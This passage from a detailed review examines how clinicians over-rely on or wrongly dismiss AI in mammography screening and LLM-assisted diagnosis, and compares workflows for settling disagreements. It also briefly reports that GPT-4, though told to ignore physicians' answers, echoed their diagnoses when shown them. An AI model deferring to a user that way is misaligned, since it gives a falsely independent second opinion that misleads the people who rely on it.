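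Experts under time pressure have less chance to find evidence that the AI is wrong. One experiment deliberately imposed this pressure on pathologists, but experts may also speed up on their own. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024) timed radiologists reading the same mammograms twice. The radiologists averaged 21 seconds per examination without AI and 13 seconds with it, although they may have been faster partly because they had seen the images six weeks earlier. Pesapane warns that radiologists notice their own tiredness but not their automation bias.

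Finally, experts accept mistakes because a good system is seldom wrong. For every 1,500 women in the NHS mammography study, the AI missed about one cancer that the human programme had diagnosed. A radiologist who carefully searches every unmarked image will almost never find anything the AI missed, and the search will be rewarded even less often as the system improves.

### Radiologists given wrong suggestions

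Studies of older computer-aided detection software had already found that it could make radiologists perform worse (Imaging Technology News, 2023). Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, tested how radiologists respond to an AI that gives them a complete assessment. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious the images look. Each mammogram came with a suggested category. The researchers chose these categories themselves but presented them as the output of a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build the radiologists' trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

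| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

On average, the inexperienced radiologists correctly rated between two and three of the 12 mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion, while the very experienced radiologists correctly rated between five and six. The inexperienced radiologists were also the most likely to follow a suggestion that made a mammogram look more suspicious than it was.

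Dratsch and colleagues did not test the radiologists without suggestions, so these figures don't show how much bad advice lowers accuracy. The gap of 60 percentage points for inexperienced readers combines the harm from wrong suggestions with the help from right ones. If these readers would have rated half the mammograms correctly on their own, right suggestions would account for about half the gap. The experiment also counted every wrong category as an error, though some neighbouring categories lead to the same follow-up for the patient.

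Experience reduced the effect but did not remove it. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with written breast-imaging cases, more advanced trainees were also less susceptible, with odds about a tenth of those for junior trainees. The simulation included only 20 trainees, so the size of that difference is very uncertain.

### Cancers the AI did not mark

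Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, studied errors of omission using mistakes that a real product had made. Ten NHS screening readers, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI. Six weeks later they read the same images with software from Lunit, which marks suspicious regions and scores them from 0 to 100. Across the 60 mammograms, the software had marked 26 cancers, missed 14, raised 14 false alarms and correctly cleared six healthy women.

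The readers' median sensitivity on the 14 missed cancers was 71% (about ten cancers) without AI and 39% (five or six) with it. Because the same people read the same images both ways, this is better evidence of harm than the comparison in Dratsch's experiment. However, the session with AI always came second, so anything else that changed between the sessions could also have affected the result.

The false alarms had the opposite effect. Readers correctly cleared 21% of those healthy women without AI and 39% with it. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports an editorial by the radiologist Paola Clauser, who attributed this to experienced readers' good judgement about false alarms. But they may have been deferring to the AI here too. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a normal mammogram on which the software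 marked three regions, with scores of only 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers would have recalled the woman without AI, but only two after seeing the marks. A low score may have reassured them about something that had worried them.

Taib and colleagues also tracked the readers' eyes. On cancers the AI had missed, readers made 0.44 fixations (moments when the gaze rests on one spot) per second with AI and 0.47 without it. On false alarms, fixations were slightly shorter with AI, at 0.54 seconds instead of 0.56. The researchers concluded that readers searched less when the AI failed to mark the right place. This is plausible, but the change is very small next to the fall in sensitivity. It comes to less than one fixation over a 25-second reading. Some readers may have looked at the tumour but trusted the software, which hadn't marked it, in which case telling them to search more thoroughly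 would do little good.

The team recommends setting such software to miss as few cancers as possible, because readers can dismiss a false alarm. But this also slows readers down. According to AuntMinnie, they took 25 seconds over an image with no marks and 34 seconds over one with four or more.

### Physicians given wrong advice by language models

A language model gives its reasons in fluent prose, which may make a mistake harder to spot than a misplaced mark. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues tested whether training protects doctors from accepting such mistakes. The 44 participants, all doctors in Pakistan, had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. Half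 of them received error-free advice, and the other half received advice in which the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six cases.

Doctors given error-free advice scored 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. Their first-choice diagnoses were right in 90.5% and 76.1% of cases, respectively. These averages include the three cases in which both groups had good advice. If the errors didn't lower scores on those three, the loss on the flawed cases was about twice as large, or 28 points. The loss was probably larger still among doctors who read the advice, because only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

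As in Dratsch's experiment, nobody worked without AI, so part of the difference comes from the benefit of good advice. Everyone had also taken the course, so the trial shows that trained doctors still make these mistakes, but not whether they make fewer than untrained doctors.

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) later tested a remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 trained physicians six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. Half the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark, and an accuracy rating and a traffic-light signal for each piece of advice. Each rating was an average from three language models of different families. Physicians who saw this information scored 7.6 points higher than the others, with a confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9.

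The researchers call this a nudge, but the traffic light also gave the physicians new information, in effect a second opinion from three other models on the advice. The light may work less well on mistakes that nobody planted. Other models can easily reject an error inserted by hand, but models tend to share their natural errors, as the image-recognition programs in Steyvers's experiment did, and the light would be green for a mistake that all the models made.

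#### Messages to patients

Doctors also review replies that an AI has drafted for them. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises an experiment by Biro and colleagues (2025). In a simulated inbox, 20 primary care doctors in the Baltimore-Washington area reviewed and edited 18 draft replies to patients, four of which contained errors. On average the doctors missed two thirds of the four, and only one doctor corrected them all.

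Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists the errors in the AI's draft messages. One draft misspelled the name of a medicine, another gave outdated advice about COVID-19 vaccination, and a third did not treat signs of a possible blood clot as urgent. The last gave general advice about stomach bugs to a child with symptoms of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes. Only five of the 20 doctors noticed that error. Afterwards, 90% of the doctors said they trusted the AI's performance, and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use.

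At least 65% of the doctors missed each error, but no more than 45% sent any given flawed draft unedited. So at least a fifth of them edited each flawed draft and still left the error in. Editing a draft is therefore poor evidence that someone has checked it. Biro and colleagues did not ask other doctors to write the replies from scratch, so it is not clear how many would have recognised the child's illness without a draft. They suggest that the 14 good drafts may have made the doctors less vigilant.

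### Do explanations help?

If the AI showed its reasons, an expert might notice bad ones and reject its answer. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in the United States. The clinicians judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused each patient's breathing to fail. They assessed two cases without AI, three with an ordinary AI model and three with a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. Half of them also saw a heatmap on the chest X-ray showing which areas the model had relied on.

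The clinicians were right 73% of the time without AI. The ordinary model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without heatmaps and by 4.4 with them. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points without heatmaps and by 9.1 with them. The heatmaps may have made no difference to the biased model's effect, since the confidence interval for the 2.3-point improvement ran from −2.7 to 7.2.

University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a biased model that predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. Its heatmap clearly highlighted the bones, which show a patient's age, rather than the lungs, but some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia. A heatmap shows where a model found its evidence but not how it used that evidence. A clinician who does not know how to read one may simply take it as a sign that the model analysed the image carefully.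 Most of these clinicians were not radiologists, who might have noticed the misplaced colours more often.

Written explanations are easier to follow. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases, each with a short description and one or two scans. A control group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's output in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of the five most likely diagnoses with a short justification for each, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The researchers left GPT-4's mistakes in place, so its accuracy differed between formats.

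| Format | GPT-4's accuracy | Radiologists' gain over the control group | How often radiologists gave GPT-4's diagnosis when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | 5.0 points | 25% to 31% |
| List of five | 65% (first choice) | 2.5 points | 63% to 80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

The ranges in the last column depend on whether the accompanying explanation was itself correct. Over-reliance was highest with the list, even though a doctor might well ask for one to avoid settling on an answer too early. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options look like a complete set, so the radiologist stops considering any others.

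Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians catch the model's errors. Their figures support this only in comparison with the list. Radiologists accepted wrong answers about as often with step-by-step reasoning as with the bare diagnosis. Part of the advantage of step-by-step reasoning over the bare diagnosis came from GPT-4 solving one more of the 20 cases in that format. Radiologists also followed GPT-4's correct answers somewhat more often. The advantage remained significant after adjusting for GPT-4's accuracy, but not when the researchers kept only the cases in which GPT-4 was consistently right or consistently wrong across formats.

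The step-by-step version made only four mistakes, so the 30% is based on very few cases. Some radiologists would have reached the same wrong diagnosis on their own. GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any of the groups of radiologists, including those who could read its reasoning.

### Planted errors and ordinary practice

AI errors are far more common in these experiments than in a hospital. The suggestions were wrong for 12 of Dratsch's 40 test mammograms, three of Qazi's six cases and four of Biro's 18 messages, and Taib's set contained 28 AI errors among 60 images. The error rate greatly affects the total harm, but has much less effect on whether an expert accepts any one error. If rare errors make people less watchful, experts may even accept a larger share of them in practice.

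In Jabbour's study, clinicians without heatmaps gained 2.9 points of accuracy from the ordinary model and lost 11.3 from the biased one. Assuming they would respond the same way at any error rate, AI would lower their average accuracy only if more than about a fifth of its outputs were biased.

A similar estimate is possible for breast screening. Among the cancers the AI missed, Taib's readers found about 45% fewer than they otherwise would have. The NHS programme had diagnosed roughly 76 cancers that the AI did not flag, so losing the same share would mean missing about 34 cancers among 115,973 women. But the AI also flagged about 282 cancers that the programme had missed. Acting on an eighth of those flags would make up for the loss, provided that further tests then found the tumours. The estimate is rough because Taib tested single readers and the NHS uses two. It suggests that over-reliance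 could harm some women even if screening as a whole improved, as long as radiologists did not dismiss nearly all the AI's correct flags.

Radiologists also read differently in an experiment than in routine screening. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues took 758 screening mammograms from a Stockholm hospital, half of them from women who received a cancer diagnosis within two years. At the original screening, at least one of the two radiologists flagged 34% of these mammograms. Three other radiologists later read them as a test set, without AI but with the usual double reading and consensus discussion, and flagged 59%.

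| | Original screening | Test without AI | Test with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images flagged by at least one reader | 34% | 59% | 46% |
| Women with cancer recalled, of 379 | 232 | 307 | 284 |
| Healthy women recalled, of 379 | 6 | 124 | 53 |

Nobody told the study radiologists how many cancers there were. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think the radiologists gradually realised that the proportion was high and became more willing to recall patients. The radiologists' lack of earlier images and biopsy records may also have contributed, as may differences between the two groups of radiologists.

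The AI, which ran at a setting meant for ordinary screening, then moved them part of the way back. With it they missed 39 cancers that they had found before and found 16 that they had missed, but they also recalled 71 fewer healthy women. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues distinguish this kind of automation bias, in which readers move towards the AI's operating point and make fewer errors of one type but more of the other, from a general increase in mistakes. A screening programme might want such a shift, for example to make its radiologists more consistent.

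Taib's results fit the same pattern, since his readers recalled fewer women when they used AI, whether it had missed a cancer or raised a false alarm. Without AI, they cleared only 21% of the healthy women in the false-alarm group, so they were probably recalling women far more readily than they would at work. In ordinary screening, they might have missed more of those 14 cancers even without AI, leaving fewer correct decisions for it to change. The fall from 71% to 39% shows that AI can change experienced readers' decisions, but it probably overstates how many more cancers they would miss in a clinic because of AI.

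There is less evidence from practice, and what exists so far is less alarming. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in which researchers compared notes from physicians who had a chatbot's help with notes from physicians who did not. A classifier could barely tell the two sets apart, which suggests that the physicians were not copying the chatbot's assessments. This result does not show what they did when the chatbot was wrong.

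In a large New York health system, 75 professionals used only 19.4% of AI-drafted replies to patients, according to *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025). *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found similarly low use in other pilots, where clinicians nearly always had to edit the drafts. Doctors in Biro's experiment, by contrast, had a draft for every message. But low use and frequent editing don't show that clinicians catch mistakes. They may discard or edit a draft because it is too long, and Biro's experiment showed that they can rewrite one without noticing a dangerous omission.

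A one-day experiment also cannot capture how habits change over months or years, as they did among the radiologists who used AI to look for blood clots. In the editorial that Hall reports, Clauser warns that even experienced radiologists who are used to a reliable system might not notice when an update to the AI or the mammography machine makes the system worse.

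## How often do experts overrule the system when it is right?

Experts also overrule the system when it is right, a mistake called under-reliance. If a radiologist dismisses a correct flag, it looks like a false alarm until the cancer is found, so the best evidence comes from screening programmes that keep records for years.

### Panels choosing between a radiologist and an AI

Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, studied what NHS arbitration panels do with flags from Google's mammography system. The study is a companion to Kelly's and also followed women for 39 months. It began with 50,000 women from two London screening centres and kept 45,602. Most of those excluded had images the AI could not process.

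The researchers put every woman's mammogram through two versions of the process. The human arm used the opinions of the two people who had originally read it. In the AI arm, the AI's decision replaced the second reader's. One centre sends only disagreements to arbitration, while the other sends every case that either reader wants to recall. In total, 8,732 cases needed an arbitration panel, 3,449 in the human arm and 5,283 in the AI arm.

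Twenty-two NHS readers, working in pairs, decided these cases again. Each pair looked at the mammogram, and the previous one, if any, before seeing the earlier readers' notes. In the AI arm, they saw the first reader's notes and the boxes the AI had drawn around suspicious areas, but not its scores. Only one of the 22 had used AI before, though all had watched a ten-minute video and studied 100 training cases labelled with the AI's decision and the correct answer.

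| | Human arm, before panel | Human arm, after panel | AI arm, before panel | AI arm, after panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, all 723 cancers | 55.7% | 48.0% | 65.4% | 49.2% |
| 352 cancers diagnosed through the original screen | 100% | 92.6% | 99.1% | 92.3% |
| 136 interval cancers | 15.4% | 5.9% | 32.4% | 8.8% |
| 235 cancers found at the next screen | 12.8% | 5.5% | 34.0% | 8.1% |
| Specificity | 91.3% | 96.5% | 88.2% | 96.8% |

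The "before" columns count a woman as recalled if either reader flagged her. Before arbitration, the AI arm was almost ten percentage points more sensitive, entirely because of cancers that were found later. After arbitration, the difference was 1.2 points, or about nine cancers, which could be due to chance. Using the AI would still have saved an estimated 40% of reading time, but it would not have found cancers noticeably earlier.

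The panels were doing their job, which is to prevent needless recalls. Without them, the AI arm would have recalled 118 of every 1,000 healthy women instead of 32. They also had little reason to suspect cancer in any one case, since only about one in fifteen of the cases they saw involved it.

They overruled the AI on 93 women with cancer whom it had correctly flagged for recall. The next table shows those decisions alongside the AI's false alarms. The figures marked "about" are calculated from percentages that Warren and colleagues report.

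| Women the AI flagged | Number flagged | Overruled by the panels |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer diagnosed through the original screen | about 332 | 13 (4%) |
| Interval cancer | about 37 | 28 (76%) |
| Cancer found at the next screen | about 68 | 52 (76%) |
| No cancer | 3,124 | 2,307 (74%) |

The panels reduced the number of recalls. They almost always accepted the AI's flags on cancers that human readers had also found at the time, but they rejected correct flags on cancers that surfaced later about as often as they rejected false alarms. In the earlier formula, *a* was no higher than *b* for the women whose cancers surfaced later.

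The human arm shows the same pattern, so distrust of the AI may not be the explanation. In the human arm, the panels removed about 59% of the correct flags on later cancers and about 60% of the false alarms. They were stricter in the AI arm, where they had more flags to consider, and both arms ended with about 4% of women recalled. The panels may have applied their own standard to every flag they reviewed, regardless of its source.

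For 84 of the 93 women, other experts had marked where the cancer was. The AI had boxed the wrong place in 36 of them, so those panels may have been right to reject the boxed area even though the woman had cancer. It had boxed only the cancer in 24, the cancer along with other spots in 20, and just one of several cancers in four. As in Kelly's study, some of the AI's correct flags were also due to chance, probably about 26 of the roughly 105 on later cancers.

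Earlier mammograms, which this AI does not process, probably played a part too. Three quarters of the 93 women had one, compared with half of all the women whose cases went to a panel in the AI arm. Radiologists worry less about a shadow that has not changed in three years. In a survey after the study, 12 of 21 readers said they thought the AI was unreliable in cases with earlier images. The AI's false boxes may also have distracted the radiologists. It drew an average of 1.27 on the cancers where the panels overruled it, compared with 0.52 on cancers overall.

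### What a panel could do with a sign it cannot see

For the 24 women whose only boxes were on the cancer, the panel looked at the right spot and still decided against a recall. Some panels may have misjudged a visible sign, but often there may have been nothing to see. *Location of AI risk markers and associated mammographic features in screening mammograms* examined AI marks on images taken two and four years before women were diagnosed with cancer. Even where the AI had marked the right place, radiologists rated 83% to 89% of the mammograms as normal or as showing only a minimal, non-specific sign. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, which used mammography that images the breast in layers, radiologists who looked again found no sign of 19 of 46 interval cancers.

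An AI may also miss the tumours that radiologists miss. Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025), in *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, had three radiologists review the screening images of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers, mixed in with normal images. The radiologists found nothing that warranted further tests in 82 of the 119. The AI gave 13.4% of those 82 a score of at least 50 out of 100, which the researchers count as evidence that it can help where radiologists see nothing. But it also scores 13.4% of women without cancer that highly, so at this threshold it did no better than chance on these tumours. Where the radiologists could see something in hindsight, it scored 51.4% of the cancers that highly.

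When an NHS panel could not see the sign that the system had flagged, it could only recall the woman or clear her. The panels rejected about 25 false alarms for every correct flag they rejected. Recalling all of these women would have meant recalling about 25 healthy women for each one with cancer, while the programme normally recalls about four. A recall might also have missed the tumour. In the Swiss programme, doctors had investigated 16 of the 119 women further after the original screen and found no cancer.

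A panel could order a test that does not depend on seeing the sign in the mammogram, if one were available. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI helps out with spotting interval breast cancers* quotes researchers who suggest offering supplemental screening to women whose AI score is above a threshold, even if their mammograms look normal. The NHS panels did not have the scores or the extra test.

Swedish researchers tried something close to this in ScreenTrustMRI, a randomised trial of magnetic resonance imaging (MRI). They used an AI designed to find women whose cancer a mammogram might miss. According to *AI pekar ut högriskgrupp för cancer efter normalt mammografisvar* (Gudmundsson, 2026), the AI scored the images of 59,810 women with normal results and rated 7.6% of them as high risk. Of the high-risk women, 1,315 joined the trial, and about half were assigned to an MRI scan.

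*Forskningsrapport Fredrik Strand 2026* (Strand, 2026) includes the interim results. The 559 MRI scans found 36 cancers, or one for every 15 or 16 women scanned. Doctors took biopsies from 71 women, about half of whom had cancer. The researchers also counted late detections, meaning interval cancers, invasive tumours larger than 15 mm and cancers that had reached the lymph nodes. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) reports that over 27 months there were 26.1 late detections per thousand women without the extra MRI and 4.8 per thousand with it. In a trial of this size, that is roughly 17 women compared with three.

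It is too early to know whether the scans save lives or are worth their cost, and the AI does not have regulatory approval. But the radiologists only had to know that enough women with high scores had a hidden cancer to justify scanning them all, and did not have to decide whether any individual score was right.

### Recalls after consensus discussions in Stockholm

The NHS panels worked on old images, so their decisions did not affect anyone's care. In an earlier Stockholm trial, ScreenTrustCAD, radiologists made such decisions about women who were waiting for their results. *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2025) analysed what happened to 54,991 women. Two radiologists and Lunit's software read each mammogram independently. If any of the three flagged it, radiologists held a consensus discussion to decide whether to recall the woman.

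| Flagged by | Women flagged | Recalled | Cancers among those recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI only | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 (22%) |
| One radiologist only | 1,858 | 263 (14.2%) | 9 (3.4%) |
| AI and one radiologist | 632 | 244 (38.6%) | 61 (25.0%) |
| Both radiologists, not the AI | 629 | 360 (57.2%) | 9 (2.5%) |
| All three | 484 | 400 (82.6%) | 137 (34.2%) |

The radiologists recalled about a third as many women after a flag from the AI alone as after a flag from a single colleague, but the women recalled after an AI flag were more than six times as likely to have cancer. Invasive cancer was found in 13% of the women recalled after an AI flag and about 3% of those recalled after a colleague's flag, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *AI-Initiated Recalls After Screening Mammography Demonstrate Higher PPV for Breast Cancer*.

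These results don't establish that radiologists are up to three times more likely to trust a person than an AI, as Murphy concludes in *Not all radiologists are buying what AI is selling*. Radiologists who were very good at picking out the real cancers among the AI's flags would also recall few women and find cancer in many of them. To know whether the radiologists dismissed too many flags, we would need to know how many of the other 1,800 women had cancer. That follow-up was still pending when the analysis appeared, according to AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* The known difference is much smaller across all flags than among only the women recalled, at about ten cancers per thousand flags from the AI alone and five per thousand from a single radiologist.

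Dembrower and colleagues suspect that radiologists underestimate the AI, but acknowledge that the signs in these images may instead be less obvious to a radiologist. One of the women whom only the AI flagged was 55 and had a 9 mm invasive tumour that had already spread to a lymph node. The radiologists discussed her case and rightly recalled her.

The table has stronger evidence of under-reliance in cases the AI had not flagged, because follow-up tests show how often the radiologists were right to overrule it. They recalled 623 unflagged women, of whom 18 (3%) had cancer. Of the 730 flagged women they recalled, 217 (30%) had cancer. Giving more weight to the AI's clearances could have spared many of the 605 unflagged women without cancer a needless recall, though at the risk of missing some of the 18 cancers.

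The Stockholm radiologists also seem to have acted on a colleague's flags when cancer was about as unlikely as it was among the AI flags that the NHS panels rejected. After a flag from a single radiologist, they recalled about 28 healthy women for each one with cancer. The AI flags that the NHS panels turned down involved about 25 healthy women for each one with cancer. The comparison is rough, because the Stockholm figure counts cancers that doctors found straight away, while the NHS figure includes cancers that surfaced up to three years later.

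### Second readers who were harder on the AI's mistakes

An experiment in Strasbourg suggests that scepticism towards an AI can also be useful. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026), Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues gave four radiologists the mammograms of 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. Each image came with boxes drawn by a first reader, either an AI called Breast-SlimView or one of five other radiologists. The boxes looked the same whoever drew them. The four radiologists, as second readers, could accept, remove or add boxes, and their decision was final. The researchers randomised who read first and whether the second reader knew who it was.

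After accounting for whether the first reading was right, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when that reading came from the AI, mainly because second readers rejected more of the AI's false alarms. Second readers also corrected more mistakes when they knew the first reader's identity (19.1%) than when they did not (13.6%). These percentages are hard to reconcile with the published counts, in which second readers corrected 213 of 446 mistakes (48%), so the direction of the difference is more reliable than its size.

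The radiologists had good reason to be sceptical, because this AI was not better than they were. The researchers set it to match the radiologists' sensitivity, and at that setting it correctly cleared 71.5% of cancer-free cases, while the radiologists who read first cleared 84.5%. Even after the second readers' corrections, the final decision was right 80.8% of the time when the AI read first and 85.0% when a radiologist did.

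Some of the AI's mistakes may also have been easier to spot. Second readers corrected 63% of its false alarms on macrocalcifications (coarse, usually harmless calcium deposits) but only 21% of those on benign masses. The statistical model accounts for whether the first reading was right but not for how obvious a mistake was, so the doubled odds may come partly from more obvious mistakes rather than from greater suspicion of the AI.

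The same four radiologists also accepted many mistakes. Across human and AI first readings, they let 201 of 394 false alarms stand and failed to correct 32 of 52 missed cancers. They dismissed 13 correct flags, all from the AI. The radiologists knew who had read first in seven of these cases but not in the other six. If prejudice against AI had caused the dismissals, there should have been more of them when the radiologists knew. Thirteen cases are too few to settle the question, but most of the tumours were small masses or subtle asymmetries, so the radiologists may not have seen enough to convince them.

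### When experts accept too much and when they reject too much

These results probably differ from those of the automation bias experiments partly because the experts saw the AI's output at a different stage. In the experiments by Dratsch and Taib, radiologists could see the AI's suggestion while they were still forming an opinion. The NHS panels had already looked through the images when they saw the AI's boxes, so they had to change their minds to accept one. Reading the images first guards against anchoring, but it can make an expert slower to accept a correct finding that she missed.

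It also matters whether the AI flags a case or clears it. Taib's readers missed many of the cancers that the AI had not marked. When both readers miss such a cancer, the case never reaches an arbitration panel. The panel sees only cases that a reader or the AI has flagged, most of them false alarms, so its most likely mistake about the AI is to reject a correct flag. The Stockholm radiologists could also make mistakes on cases the AI had cleared, because a colleague had sometimes flagged them. When both colleagues had flagged a woman whom the AI had cleared, the radiologists usually recalled her.

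Visibility may explain how a radiologist can make both mistakes in the same session even if her trust in the software stays the same. If she checks a flag by looking at the marked spot, she will tend to accept a false alarm on a harmless mass that looks like cancer and reject a correct flag on a cancer that looks like normal tissue. The NHS panels' decisions fit this account. They overruled 4% of the AI's flags on cancers that human readers had found at the time, but 76% of its flags on cancers found later.

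Telling her to trust the AI more would lead her to accept more of its correct flags but also more of its false alarms. To reject fewer correct flags and accept fewer false alarms, she needs information that helps her tell them apart when the image alone isn't enough. Warren and colleagues suggest showing readers the AI's confidence in each box and telling them afterwards which women turned out to have cancer.

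## Which procedures for second opinions and disagreements work?

A hospital that uses an AI system has to choose when its experts see the AI's output, which cases they read and who settles a disagreement. These choices affect which mistakes reach the patient, even when the experts and the AI stay the same. Hospitals and researchers have tried six main procedures.

| Procedure | Steps | Mistake it guards against |
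|---|---|---|
| AI shown during the read | The expert opens the case with the AI's marks or diagnosis visible, then decides. | The expert overlooks something the AI found. |
| AI shown after the expert commits | The expert records an answer, sees the AI's output, then keeps or revises her answer. | The expert adopts the AI's mistake without forming her own view. |
| AI as independent second reader | The expert and the AI assess the case separately, and another person settles any disagreement. | One reader's mistake goes unnoticed. |
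| Referral of uncertain cases | The AI decides the cases where it is confident, and the expert decides the rest. | The AI decides cases where it is unreliable, or the expert overrules it where it is reliable. |
| Background alerts | The expert works as usual, and the AI interrupts only when it detects a likely error. | The expert makes a slip, or stops reading advice because there is too much of it. |
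| Approval afterwards | The AI assesses the patient and drafts a plan, which the expert edits, approves or rejects. | The AI's mistake reaches the patient unchecked. |

### Before or after the expert commits

Making experts commit to their own view before they see the AI's answer should protect them from anchoring on it. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, compared this order with showing the AI's answer first. Seventy American physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases, the same ones as in Goh's trial, with a version of GPT-4 that the researchers had instructed to act as a collaborator.

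Forty-three of the physicians wrote down their diagnoses and next steps using ordinary references, then pasted the case and their answers into the system. The other 27 pasted in the case and read the AI's analysis before answering. In both groups, the system could then produce a table of the proposed diagnoses, showing whether the physician, the AI or both had suggested each one and the points for and against it. Physicians could discuss the case with the AI before giving their final answers.

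The physicians who committed to an answer before seeing the AI's analysis scored 75% at first and 82% after seeing it. Those who saw the analysis first scored 85%, and the AI alone averaged 87%. The three-point difference between the two groups could be due to chance. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts of the score that matter most to a patient, physicians who saw the analysis first scored 8.9 points higher (confidence interval 1.1 to 16).

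Physicians who see the AI's answer first probably overrule it less often, both when it is right and when it is wrong, which lowers both *b* and *a* in the earlier formula. The AI was well ahead of the physicians on these cases, so they had more to gain from the lower *b* than to lose from the lower *a*. With a weaker AI, overruling it less often would make them less accurate. Everett and colleagues also warn that written cases may favour language models, which have trained on many similar texts.

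Committing first still has a practical advantage, because it shows how physicians change their answers after seeing the AI's analysis. Physicians in that group improved their diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases and made them worse in 12. The researchers could not have counted these changes without the recorded first answers, and a hospital that shows the AI's output from the start cannot tell how often its doctors give up a correct answer.

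The order also affected the AI's answers, even though the researchers had told the model to ignore the physician's answers when it analysed the case. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when the model had received them, and 3% of the time when it had not. The physicians who gave their diagnoses first were getting a less independent second opinion than they may have thought. A hospital could avoid this by running the AI on the case alone, then giving it the physician's answer only to compare the two.

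Everett and colleagues credit the collaborative design for the improvement, because ordinary access to GPT-4 had not helped physicians on the same cases in Goh's trial. Other differences may also explain it. Only 8% of the physicians were new to generative AI, compared with 32% in the earlier trial, and a facilitator showed everyone how to paste in the whole case. The 75% baseline came from the first answers of physicians who later revised them, so part of their gain may have come from looking at the case again. When physicians committed to an answer first, the comparison table failed to appear in 10% of cases, and a third of these physicians never discussed anything with the AI.

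### AI as an independent second reader

Separate readings prevent both kinds of anchoring, but they leave disagreements for someone else to settle. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) pooled 13 studies covering about a million screening examinations. When AI replaced one of two radiologists, screening found 2% fewer cancers and recalled 12% more women, but neither difference was statistically significant.

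The number of recalls depends heavily on how a programme settles disagreements. One of the studies simulated a German clinic that recalled every woman whom either the AI or a single radiologist flagged. The clinic would have recalled up to 25% of women instead of 13%, both unusually high rates, without finding any additional cancers. Programmes that use arbitration avoid most of those recalls, but Sossavi and colleagues warn that arbitration may just move the second reader's work to the panel.

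In three of the studies, there was also no panel that looked at the AI's flags. When the AI and the first radiologist disagreed, the researchers used the panel's original decision or, if no panel had met, the second radiologist's original reading. So if both radiologists had cleared a woman and only the AI flagged her, the researchers counted her as cleared. These simulations therefore could not have shown the AI finding a cancer that both radiologists had missed. The NHS arbitration panels did look at such flags, and rejected most of the correct ones.

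There is much less evidence about showing radiologists the AI's marks while they read the images. Sossavi and colleagues found only two studies of this. Together they suggest that radiologists detect 31% more cancers when they see the marks, but the confidence interval runs from 10% fewer to 91% more.

### Referring uncertain cases to the expert

Agarwal's calculations suggested that most X-rays should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who doesn't see its output. Referral systems divide the work in roughly this way. Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, simulated one using mammograms from the German screening programme. Their AI gives each examination a score between 0 and 1, and two thresholds divide the scores into three ranges:

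- If the score is below the lower threshold, the radiologist receives a report already filled in as normal.
- If the score is between the thresholds, the radiologist reads the images without seeing the AI's assessment.
- If the score is above the upper threshold, the radiologist also reads the images unaided, but a warning appears if she then rates them as normal or benign.

Leibig and colleagues call the warning a safety net. It guards against a missed cancer without influencing the radiologist's first reading. The researchers tested the system on 82,851 examinations from two clinics whose images the AI had not trained on.

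| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 87.2% | 93.4% |
| AI alone | 84.6% | 91.3% |
| Referral system | 89.8% | 94.3% |

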